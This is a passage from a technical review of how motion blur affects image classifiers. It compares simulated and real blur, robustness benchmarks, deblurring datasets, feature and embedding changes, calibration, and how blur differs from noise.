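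Averaging light is closer to what a sensor does, but it can't recover light that the sharp frames didn't record. If the lamp is ten times brighter than the sensor's maximum, the sharp frame still stores 255. In a real exposure, each pixel of the streak would receive 10/8 of the maximum and be pure white. Averaging the light in the sharp frames gives 99, a dark grey.

Simulated blur also leaves too little noise in the picture, because blurring a finished photograph smooths its noise along with its contents. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, averaging eight of them cuts it by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and averaging 11 video frames cuts it by about 3.3. In a real exposure, the noise is added after the blur, so the blur doesn't reduce it.

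### Whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over

In 2020, two groups of researchers reached apparently opposite conclusions about tests like ImageNet-C. Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They call a distribution shift natural only if its test pictures are unmodified, and synthetic if someone has altered existing pictures to test robustness. ImageNet-C is synthetic by this definition.

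Models that do better on ordinary pictures usually do better on shifted ones too, so Taori and colleagues first removed this effect. They took 78 models with standard training and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted pictures from accuracy on ordinary ones, with both accuracies converted to log-odds. Let $\beta(x)$ be the prediction for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

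$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is its accuracy on ordinary pictures and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on shifted ones.

A model can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate than a standard model on shifted pictures. One ResNet-50 trained on simulated motion blur had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. But its accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 67.5%, compared with 76% for a standard ResNet-50, so it was still less accurate on the new photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask whether a method raises accuracy on the shifted pictures.

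They then tested whether models with high effective robustness on synthetic corruptions also had it on natural shifts. These are the correlations across models with non-standard training:

| Natural test set | Average of all corruptions | ImageNet-C's motion blur |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied scenes | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet video frames | 0.60 | 0.58 |
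| YouTube video frames | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic corruptions at best weakly predicts robustness to natural shifts.

Both columns are highest for video frames, but this is weak evidence about real motion blur because very blurry frames were removed from the video sets. None of the other sets is a collection of blurry photographs. The study therefore shows that a model that tolerates simulated blur won't necessarily cope with new scenes or unusual objects, but it doesn't test whether performance on simulated blur predicts performance on real blur. Taori and colleagues say that a particular synthetic corruption may still predict a particular natural shift.

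### A test on real blurry photographs

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested whether simulated blur stands in for real blur by comparing models' errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs with their errors on real blurry photographs. They collected 1,000 photographs covering 100 ImageNet classes by searching Flickr for each class name together with the word "blurry", and called the collection Real Blurry Images.

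The table shows top-1 error rates as percentages. All the models except ResNet-152 are versions of ResNet-50. AugMix blends randomly altered copies of each training picture, and DeepAugment distorts training pictures by passing them through an image-processing network that has been deliberately altered.

| Model | Sharp | Simulated motion blur | Mean of four simulated blurs | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
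| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 61 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Pretraining on 21,000 classes | 22.4 | 53 | 59 | 54.8 |
| Added attention layers | 22.4 | 56 | 62 | 56.5 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 72 | 74 | 71.6 |
| Training with speckle noise | 24.2 | 60 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Training on pictures repainted in artistic styles | 25.4 | 55 | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 46 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 51 | 55 | 54.2 |
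| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 39 | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 52 | 58 | 54.3 |

ResNet-152's figure for motion blur follows from its CE of 66; the other figures are as published.

Robustness to simulated blur seems to carry over to real blur, since the models rank in nearly the same order on both. The rank correlation with results on real photographs (1 would mean identical orders) is 0.94 for the mean of the four simulated blurs and 0.95 for simulated motion blur alone. General accuracy can't fully explain this agreement. The network with both DeepAugment and AugMix has a slightly higher error rate than the plain ResNet-50 on sharp pictures, but its error rate on real blurry ones is seven points lower.

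The improvements are much smaller on photographs with real blur. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment cuts the mean error on simulated blur from 55% to 45%, but the error on real blur only from 54.2% to 51.7%. In a line fitted to all the models except the adversarially trained one, a three-point gain on simulated blur goes with a gain of about one point on real blur.

AugMix may do especially well on the simulated test because its augmentation resembles simulated blur. The copies it blends are often shifted relative to one another, and Sayed and Brostow note that such a blend roughly approximates blur. Used alone, AugMix has an error five points lower than DeepAugment's on simulated motion blur, but the two are nearly equal on the real photographs. Alternatively, some of the Flickr pictures may be too blurred for any model to recognise, which would limit every method's gains.

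The difference of 2.5 points is also uncertain, because 1,000 photographs is a small sample. If a model's true error rate is $p$, the standard error of the rate measured on $n$ photographs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. If each model had seen its own random sample, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 2.2 points. A difference of 2.5 points would then be only 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

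Both models were tested on the same photographs, so a paired comparison would be more precise. The difference in their error rates depends only on the photographs that exactly one model labels correctly. If these make up 10% of the set, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.0 point and the improvement is 2.5 standard errors. If they make up 20%, the standard error is 1.4 points and the improvement is 1.8 standard errors. This share cannot be calculated from the published error rates alone.

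The seven-point gap between the plain ResNet-50 and the network with both methods is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is more than three standard errors even without pairing the results by photograph. But four of the models have errors between 54.2% and 54.8%, and their order could well change with another 1,000 photographs.

The collection also mixes different kinds of blur, because people call a photograph blurry whether the camera moved, the subject moved or the lens was out of focus. The pictures aren't labeled by type of blur, so the real-blur column can't show whether ImageNet-C's motion blur or its defocus blur is the better imitation.

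There is also no sharp version of each photograph, so the amount of error due to blur is unknown. New photographs can be harder for reasons besides blur. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that models lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 without any added blur, although a later analysis reduced the estimate to 3.6 points after correcting for how the set was built.

### What deblurring research has learned

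Deblurring researchers have studied the difference between simulated and real blur more closely, because they train networks on pairs of blurred and sharp pictures. Real pairs are hard to collect, since one sensor can't take a long and a short exposure of the same moment. Several groups have used a beam splitter to send the same light to two cameras with different exposure times, and another used a robot arm to repeat the same camera movement.

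| Dataset | How the blurred pictures were made | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GoPro | Averaged video frames | 3,214 |
| RealBlur | Camera exposures, beam splitter | 4,738 |
| BSD | Camera exposures, beam splitter | 33,000 |
| RBVD | Camera exposures, robot arm | 2,164 |
| GS-Blur | Averaged views of 3D models | 156,209 |
| iPhoneBlur | Averaged video frames | 7,400 |
| GS-RealBlur | Handheld camera exposures | 13,209 |

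The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), which measures how closely the restored picture matches the sharp one. A rise of 1 dB means the average squared error has fallen by about 21%.

Lee and colleagues trained the deblurring network NAFNet on several datasets and tested it on real blurred pictures from RSBlur, another beam-splitter dataset. It scored 24.97 dB after training on GoPro's averaged frames and 33.72 dB after training on RSBlur, so the squared error was about 7.5 times as large with GoPro training.

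That comparison makes simulation look worse than it is, because the two training sets also differ in their cameras and scenes. Training on real blur from BSD gave 30.63 dB, while training on GS-Blur's simulated blur gave 32.30 dB. Training on a large, varied simulation therefore worked better than training on real blur from a different camera.

When Lee and colleagues left out the noise they normally add to GS-Blur, the score on RSBlur fell from 32.30 to 30.99 dB. Leaving out separately moving objects lowered it by only 0.01 dB. This supports the idea that a lack of noise is one of the main faults of simulated pictures, at least for deblurring.

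Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GS-RealBlur*, compared real and simulated blur more fairly by using the same scenes for both. They filmed each scene twice with a phone, handheld for blurred frames and on a stabilising mount for sharp ones. They then built a 3D model from the sharp frames, estimated the camera's position for each blurred frame, and rendered a matching sharp picture. The model also let them simulate blur the way GS-Blur does.

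A network trained on the real blur scored 27.48 dB on RealBlur's test pictures, compared with 27.11 dB for one trained on the simulated blur. The 0.37 dB difference corresponds to roughly 8% less squared error, a far smaller advantage for real blur than the comparison between GoPro and RSBlur suggests. The method needs a still scene, so the result applies mainly to blur from camera movement, not from moving subjects.

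Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the limited number of frames, to blurring pictures that the camera's software has already processed, and to unrealistic noise and overexposed pixels.

The choice of camera and the strength of the blur can matter as much as whether the blur is real. Al Shafi and Alam tested six deblurring networks trained on GoPro on a second dataset, iPhoneBlur. The networks scored 6.1 to 7.1 dB lower than on GoPro's test images, although both datasets consist of averaged video frames.

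Al Shafi and Alam also compared how strongly blur suppresses fine detail in different datasets. They take the similar values for iPhoneBlur (2.32) and RealBlur-J (2.24), one of two versions of RealBlur, as evidence that iPhoneBlur is realistic. But the value for the other version, RealBlur-R, was only 0.68, and its blur is just as real. Agreement on this measure is therefore weak evidence that simulated blur is realistic.

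None of these scores measures classification, and the new datasets are not designed for it. Each iPhoneBlur picture comes with information on image quality, motion and camera processing, but not the class of the object. Chen and colleagues describe GS-RealBlur as a set of picture pairs for deblurring, and they used a detector to find the people, vehicles and animals in them. GS-Blur starts from photographs of 26 known object classes, which could supply labels, but its blur is simulated. Real Blurry Images has class labels and real blur but, unlike the paired datasets, no sharp counterparts.

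RealBlur has no object labels, so to test an object detector on it, Sayed and Brostow ran a stronger detector on the sharp picture of each pair and used its boxes as the correct answers for the blurred one. On a scale from 0 to 100, their original detector scored 42.4 on the sharp pictures and 29.0 on the blurred ones. After training on simulated camera shake, it scored 35.6 on the blurred pictures, recovering about half the loss.

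This is direct evidence that training on simulated blur helps with real blur. The stronger detector also makes mistakes, so the scores measure agreement with it rather than true accuracy. For classification, researchers could instead have people label the sharp picture in each pair, then measure how much real blur lowers accuracy on the same scene.

### A natural shift with a synthetic test

Cameras produce motion blur without anyone altering the picture, so a set of unmodified blurry photographs would meet Taori and colleagues' definition of a natural distribution shift. In such photographs, blur often comes with dim light, noise, overexposed lamps and subjects that move separately from the background.

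ImageNet-C adds synthetic motion blur to photographs that were mostly sharp and well lit. This separates blur from the conditions that usually accompany it, so a drop in accuracy can only come from the blur. Because those conditions are missing, the size of the drop is not an estimate of how many errors a model will make on blurry photographs from a particular camera.

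## What motion blur does to a network's features

Motion blur starts to disrupt a network's features in the first layer, where simple arithmetic gives the effect of straight motion exactly. Its effects on deeper layers are harder to trace, and much of the evidence about them comes from other kinds of blur.

### The first layer

Many filters in a trained network's first layer respond to stripes or edges of a particular width and orientation. For example, a 4×4-pixel filter might have column weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1. When it lies over fine vertical stripes, with two columns of brightness 80 followed by two of brightness 0, each row contributes 80 + 80 − 0 − 0 = 160, so the four rows give an output of 640.

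If the picture slides eight pixels horizontally during the exposure, the whole area turns an even grey of brightness 40, as the transfer function predicts for stripes that repeat every four pixels. The filter's output is then 4 × (40 + 40 − 40 − 40) = 0. If the stripes and the filter are both horizontal, the same blur leaves the stripes intact and the output stays at 640.

Stripes of this width keep most of their contrast only if they run nearly parallel to the motion. They keep 82% when tilted 10 degrees from the direction of motion, none at 30 degrees, and less than a quarter at steeper angles. Trained filters respond to a range of widths and angles, so their output on a real photograph usually drops but not to zero.

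Both the filter and the blur are convolutions, and two convolutions give the same result in either order. Leaving aside sensor noise and the picture's borders,

$$w * (k * S) = k * (w * S)$$

where $S$ is the sharp picture, $k$ the blur kernel and $w$ the filter. Filtering a blurred picture is therefore the same as filtering the sharp one and then blurring the output. As the example filter moves sideways across the sharp stripes, its output runs 640, 0, −640, 0 and repeats. Averaging eight neighbouring values gives zero.

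Most convolutional networks then replace negative outputs with zero, and after this step the order matters. The sharp picture leaves 640, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 160, which later layers can use as a sign of fine stripes. In the blurred picture, the positive and negative values have already cancelled, so the output is zero.

### Texture and local shape

This loss reduces accuracy only if the network relies on fine detail. A 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues suggested that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture. They used an image-processing network to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. If networks do depend on texture, motion blur should greatly reduce their accuracy, because it smears fine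 surface patterns before it hides large outlines.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that interpretation. They point out that the textures in the 2019 pictures contained parts of the second object's outline and filled the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

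Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in 16 broad categories. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves strong edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

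| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

They conclude that the standard ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, but texture probably matters more than it appears from the first column. By their measure, smoothing left about half the texture in place, and they mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Telling a dog from a car also takes less detail than telling two breeds of dog apart. When they repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, smoothing left only 62% of the accuracy on average, and the 6 × 6 shuffle left 24%. Chesapeake Bay retrievers and bath towels were among the classes that depended most on texture.

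Whether a network relies on texture or local shape matters less for blur, because blur damages both. Burgert and colleagues also tested a box blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of a square around it. An 11-pixel box left 19% of the texture and 36% of the shape, compared with 52% and 80% for their edge-preserving filter. A box blur is the same as a horizontal motion blur followed by a vertical one of equal length. A single straight motion does half of this damage, mainly to edges that lie across the direction of motion. A network that relies on local shape should therefore be sensitive to motion blur too.

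The accuracy loss from blur may also depend on the type of image. Smoothing texture lowered accuracy substantially on all five aerial and satellite datasets tested, so blur could be especially harmful for such images. Medical classifiers often relied more on colour, which blur preserves across large, evenly coloured areas.

Camouflaged animals are an extreme case, since little besides fine texture may separate them from the background. *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding such animals in corrupted pictures, reports that two models got much worse between blur severities 3 and 4. The paper suggests that texture features stop being useful around there, but uneven steps between the severity levels could also produce the sudden drop.

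### Deeper layers

A small change in a network's first layer can grow as it passes through later layers. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Dodge and Karam compared a network's responses to sharp and blurred versions of a photograph of a Persian cat. Blur changed the responses of the first convolutional layer only slightly, but it changed the responses of the last convolutional layer a great deal.

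Vasiljevic and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in VGG-16, which shrinks its feature maps at five pooling layers. Each position in a pooling layer has one response per channel, where a channel is the output of one filter. The researchers recorded only whether each response was positive or zero, then counted how many of these on/off values differed at each position between a sharp picture and a copy with defocus blur of radius 8. For example, if 128 of the 512 channels at a position in the fifth pooling layer switched on or off, the difference there would be 25%.

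The ordinary VGG-16 gave clearly different strings at all five layers. After fine-tuning on sharp and defocused pictures, the strings still differed in the early layers, but somewhat less at the fourth layer and much less at the fifth. The tuned network's later layers had learned to produce similar features from different inputs, but its early layers had not learned to cancel the effect of blur.

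Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that early layers may cover too small an area to account for blur, and the network's dimensions support this. Each value in the first pooling layer depends on an area of 6 × 6 pixels, while the blur disk was about 11 pixels wide at the scale they used. Within six pixels, a blurred edge can look just like the soft edge of a shadow. A value in the fifth pooling layer depends on an area up to 212 pixels wide, which contains much more evidence about what the object is.

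Their comparison shows only one example picture. Both studies used blur that spreads equally in all directions, so applying the results to motion blur is an inference. Straight motion should disturb fewer early responses than a disk-shaped blur of the same width, because it preserves detail parallel to the motion. The agreement in later layers may not hold for motion blur either, since a network tuned on defocus did slightly worse on horizontal motion blur than the original VGG-16.

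Blur may also affect objects and scenes differently. *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring* (2024) used two ResNet-18 networks, one to recognise objects and one to recognise scenes. On a simplified map of the features, which covered only a few classes, blur moved the object features as a group out of the region that sharp pictures occupied. The scene features stayed within the region of sharp pictures, perhaps because a scene's broad layout survives blur.

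### Embeddings in large encoders

An encoder's final list of features for a picture is its embedding. CLIP compares it with an embedding of each label's text. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, studied how corruptions change the arrangement of these picture embeddings. Let $\bar{z}_c$ be the average embedding of class $c$, $\bar{z}$ the average over all classes together, and $C$ the number of classes. The variance between classes is

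$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left\|\bar{z}_c - \bar{z}\right\|^2$$

A high $V_{\text{between}}$ means that the classes lie far apart. Both this variance and the variance within each class shrank as severity rose for all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, including motion blur. Blurred pictures of cats and lorries therefore have more similar embeddings than sharp ones do. On CIFAR-100-C, a set of small corrupted pictures in 100 classes, the correlation between $V_{\text{between}}$ and accuracy was 0.98 over 76 conditions (15 corruptions at five severities, plus the clean pictures).

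Bao and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a simplified two-class model. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so anything a corruption adds leaves less room for the rest. In the model,

$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{m}{m + r + s^2 q}$$

where $m$ is the strength of the features that identify the class, $r$ that of unrelated features such as the background, $s$ the severity, and $q$ the strength of what the corruption adds. With $m = r = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the variance is 0.5 for a clean picture, 0.4 at $s = 1$ and 0.25 at $s = 2$.

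The class features do not weaken in this model. Scaling all features down by the same factor can't change which label scores highest, so the errors must come from what the corruption adds. The corruption may shift all blurred pictures towards certain labels or add random variation. Real motion blur also removes class detail, an effect the model leaves out. The shrinkage is therefore a good indicator of lost accuracy but only partly explains it.

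*Uniformity First* (2025) tried rewording CLIP's labels to name the corruption, using texts similar to "a photo of a dog corrupted by motion blur" and several synonyms for each corruption. Accuracy did not recover, which suggests that the problem is in how CLIP encodes the picture. The paper concludes that CLIP represents image quality poorly. Corruptions can still leave a strong trace in the embedding, because blurred pictures can share a shift that has little to do with CLIP's embedding of the word "blur".

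Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, altered each picture at several strengths and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing all the resulting embeddings. A radius of 0 means that the embedding never moves, and 1 is the maximum. Under defocus blur, the average radius was 0.108 for a large CLIP model and 0.146 for DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. If the two most distant embeddings set the size of the ball, they are about 12 degrees apart for CLIP and 17 degrees apart for DINOv2.

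Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. Defocus and glass blur were the closest of the nine alterations to motion blur, which was not included. Defocus lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 60.1%, and glass blur lowered it to 59.0%. The largest DINOv2 model's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.2% with defocus and to 82.9% with glass blur.

Liu and colleagues write that defocus moved the embeddings the most and also reduced accuracy the most, but in their figures for CLIP, glass blur reduced accuracy more. The distance an embedding moves therefore doesn't by itself determine the loss of accuracy. An error occurs when the embedding leaves the region of the correct label, which can happen after a short move and may not happen after a long one.

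### Lost from the picture or unused by the network

A blurred picture may no longer contain the evidence needed to recognise an object, or it may contain evidence that the network fails to use. Information theory separates the two. Let $Y$ be the true label, $X$ the sharp picture, $B$ its blurred version and $Z$ the embedding that the network computes from $B$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a picture without outside help can't add information about its label, so

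$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;B) \ge I(Y;Z)$$

The camera causes the drop from $I(Y;X)$ to $I(Y;B)$, so changing the classifier can't reverse it. Better training may reduce the drop from $I(Y;B)$ to $I(Y;Z)$, which happens in the network. The last step, from embedding to label, can also waste information.

These quantities are hard to calculate for photographs, but if a network becomes more accurate on the same blurred pictures, the pictures must have contained usable evidence. After tuning on blurred images, VGG-16 recovered most of the accuracy it had lost to defocus, so the defocused pictures still contained most of the evidence it needed.

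Bao and colleagues adapted a large CLIP model to unlabelled test pictures so that its predicted classes moved farther apart. Accuracy on ImageNet-C's most severe motion blur rose from 41.0% to 46.6%. Some of this gain may have little to do with blur, because averaging several wordings of each label, without adapting the network, already gave 44.2%. Even so, the original classifier failed to use some of the evidence in the blurred pictures.

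Networks can also discard local information when they summarise a whole picture in an embedding. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, using five large encoders with frozen weights. They applied straight motion blur to one small square in half of a set of 1,024 × 1,024-pixel chest X-rays. The blur was 11, 21 or 31 pixels long and ran either vertically, like the movement of the diaphragm, or sideways, like that of the heart wall. They then used a simple classifier to detect from each X-ray's embedding whether it contained a blurred square.

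The classifier's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random altered X-ray above a random unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. With squares 16 pixels wide, every encoder scored between 0.500 and 0.506. With squares 64 pixels wide, which still cover only 0.39% of the X-ray, scores ranged from about 0.52 for the weakest encoders to 0.77 for the best.

These encoders combine the features of all their patches into one embedding. When Muthyala and colleagues used only the features of patches that overlapped the altered square, the AUC rose to nearly 1. They conclude that the information reaches the last layer and disappears when the encoder combines the patches.

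The near-perfect score warrants some caution. An average over a few patches looks different from an average over hundreds even without blur, so the comparison is fair only if the unaltered X-rays were averaged in the same way. The score is also surprisingly high, given that a network trained on a small window around the altered spot reached only 0.685 for the smallest squares of Gaussian blur.

The test on real lesions is more convincing, because it compared lesions with regions of the same size from X-rays without that type of lesion. Local features gave an AUC of at least 0.899 for every encoder and lesion type. This supports the idea that summarising loses small details, though the test didn't involve blur.

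A network should often ignore a small blurred square, since a smudge in the corner shouldn't change a photograph's label. But ignoring it is a problem when the square contains the subject, such as a distant bird flying across a sharp sky. The blur in the experiment also differs from ordinary camera shake, which affects every patch of the picture.

### Confidence on blurred pictures

A classifier that makes more mistakes on blurred pictures is less dangerous if its confidence also falls. VGG-16 became less confident under strong defocus, with much higher entropy in its predictions. Under milder defocus of radius 4, average entropy was 2.61, the same as for an even guess among about 14 labels.

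Vasiljevic and colleagues also report cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true label. If a network's probabilities match how often it is right, its average entropy equals its average cross-entropy. On sharp pictures, entropy averaged 1.18 and cross-entropy 1.21. Under strong defocus, they averaged 3.80 and 3.87. VGG-16 was therefore only slightly overconfident on average, even when blur caused many errors. Fine-tuning on blurred pictures lowered both values under strong defocus to about 1.7, so the network's greater confidence was justified.

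Overconfidence on some pictures can cancel underconfidence on others in these averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting $N$ predictions into groups $G_j$ of similar confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{|G_j|}{N}\left|\mathrm{accuracy}(G_j) - \mathrm{confidence}(G_j)\right|$$

If a model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, that group has an error of 0.20.

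Recent calibration results mostly come from other tasks or other kinds of blur. In *COD10K-C*, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the best-calibrated detector rose from 0.024 on clean images to 0.039 on corrupted ones. The ECE of a detector with a component for estimating uncertainty rose from 0.029 to 0.035. These figures pool motion blur with other corruptions. If the calculation counts every pixel, large areas of easy background may also keep the ECE low.

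*Know What You do Not Know* (2025) asked three vision-language models to state their confidence in answers about corrupted images. The models were generally overconfident. GPT-4V, now an old model, was the best calibrated and came especially close to perfect calibration under defocus blur.

Confidence can be a poor warning signal even without blur. Erol calculated it from the probabilities a model assigned to the words of its answer. For the compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it stayed at about 0.999 on VQAv2, although only 55.6% of the answers were right. The measure partly reflects how predictable the wording is, but an app that used it to decide when to request a sharper photograph would almost never do so.

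## How motion blur differs from random noise

Noise adds a random pattern to a picture, whatever the picture shows. Motion blur only weakens detail that is already there, so its effect depends on the scene. This difference matters for training. Networks trained on noisy pictures become much more accurate on noisy pictures, but their accuracy on motion-blurred pictures has changed by anything from a loss of nearly ten percentage points to a gain of about eight.

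### One row of pixels

The first line below shows a row of twelve pixels crossing an edge where brightness jumps from 20 to 100. The second shows the same row after a four-pixel blur, and the third shows it with random noise.

| | Brightness along the row |
|---|---|
| Sharp | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Blurred | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 100, 100 |
| Noisy | 26, 11, 23, 32, 15, 13, 110, 96, 89, 108, 102, 95 |

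Blur changes only the three pixels next to the edge, and it would leave a blank wall unchanged. Noise changes all twelve pixels, and it would alter a blank wall too. The edge is still obvious in the noisy row, where brightness jumps by 97 from one pixel to the next, while the largest jump in the blurred row is 20.

Real sensor noise depends slightly on the scene, because the random arrival of photons causes larger fluctuations in bright areas. The Gaussian noise in most experiments has the same strength everywhere, except where the program clips pixel values to the allowed range.

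The two also differ in spatial frequency. With $\hat{S}(u)$ for the sharp picture's content at frequency $u$, $\hat{N}(u)$ for the noise and $H(u)$ for the blur's transfer function, the changes to the picture are

$$\text{noise: } \hat{N}(u) \qquad\qquad \text{blur: } \big(H(u)-1\big)\,\hat{S}(u)$$

On average, Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency. The change from blur depends on how much the picture contained at that frequency in the first place. In natural photographs, contrast falls roughly in proportion to frequency. Under that assumption, an eight-pixel straight blur centred on the original position gives these values along the direction of motion, in arbitrary units:

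| Stripes repeat every | Contrast in the sharp picture | Change from blur | Change from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 32 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 16 pixels | 16 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 8 pixels | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 5.3 pixels | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 4 pixels | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 pixels | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Blur changes stripes of medium width the most, because broad stripes mostly survive it and the finest stripes were already faint. Noise does the most harm to the finest stripes, where it is stronger than the picture. Blur does not affect variation perpendicular to the motion, but noise is just as strong in that direction.

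### False responses and missing responses

Motion blur can make a filter in a network's first layer miss a pattern that is in the scene. For the 4 × 4 stripe filter from the previous section, an eight-pixel blur across the stripes lowers the average output from 160 to 0.

Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose the camera photographs a blank wall and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. The filter adds and subtracts 16 noisy pixels, so its output has a standard deviation of √16 × 20 = 80. After the network replaces negative values with zero, the average output is about 32. Later layers therefore receive a fifth of the signal that real stripes would produce, although the wall has no stripes.

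Some direct evidence for this difference comes from *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, in which blur only slightly changed the responses in VGG-16's first layer, while noise set off many extra ones. The last layer's responses to the noisy picture looked less noisy but still differed greatly from those to the sharp picture. This was a visual comparison of a single photograph, and it used Gaussian blur rather than motion blur. *DeepCorrect* (2017), which also uses Gaussian blur, examines how susceptible individual filters are to noise and blur.

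In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) compared first-layer outputs for clean and noisy pictures and described filters that "fire erratically" when fine detail is present. They then trained networks with a penalty for uneven outputs in that layer. The penalty was the sum of the absolute differences between each output and its neighbours to the right and below.

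On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, the penalty cut the average error from 40.9% to 35.9% and improved results on both noise and blur, but error on clean images rose from 11.8% to 14.8%. Smoother early features could help with noise by suppressing false responses, and with blur by making the network depend less on fine detail.

None of these studies counted false and missing responses under motion blur. The contrast between the two rests mostly on the arithmetic.

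### The frequency account

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tried to explain why a training method that helps with one corruption can harm performance on another. They first measured which frequencies each corruption changes. For a picture $X$ and its corrupted version $C(X)$, they computed

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\big|\mathcal{F}(C(X)-X)\big|\,\right]$$

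where $\mathcal{F}$ splits the difference into frequencies and the average runs over many pictures. Fog and low contrast mostly change low frequencies. Noise changes all frequencies equally, which makes it a high-frequency corruption relative to natural pictures. Many blurs also belong on the high-frequency side, since they remove or alter fine detail.

Next, they measured which frequencies a network is sensitive to. They added a faint striped pattern of a single frequency and direction to the test pictures, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for other patterns of equal strength. They then plotted the error rates as a heat map. A network with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with random Gaussian noise added to the pictures greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. Adversarial training had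 a similar effect.

Yin and colleagues concluded that training on noise biases a network towards low-frequency information. Such training should therefore help with noise and many blurs, which mostly affect high frequencies, but lower accuracy under fog and low contrast.

One of their experiments shows a limit of this account. They made random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. Accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, although the heat map showed better tolerance of low-frequency patterns. This kind of spectrum measures how strong each frequency is but not how the frequencies line up. In blur, unlike in noise, they line up with the edges of the scene.

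The heat map is also limited as a guide to blur because it shows how a network responds to added stripes, whereas blur removes stripes already in the picture. A network that ignores a frequency altogether will tolerate both changes. But a network might instead learn to use a frequency only when it is strong. It could then tolerate faint added stripes and still fail when blur removes the real ones.

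### Noise training on small pictures

The claim can be checked against motion blur on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained one network normally and another with noise of standard deviation up to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Yin and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment with the same type of network, and also trained a network behind a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail from every picture before the network receives it. The table gives top-1 accuracy as a percentage, averaged over five severities.

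| Test pictures | Ford and colleagues: standard | Ford and colleagues: noise-trained | Yin and colleagues: standard | Yin and colleagues: noise-trained | Yin and colleagues: low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 91.8 | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 79.6 | 56.8 | 80.5 | 87.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 79.1 | 89.3 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 89.9 |
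| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 80.0 | 84.6 | 83.7 | 90.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 71.6 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 86.1 |
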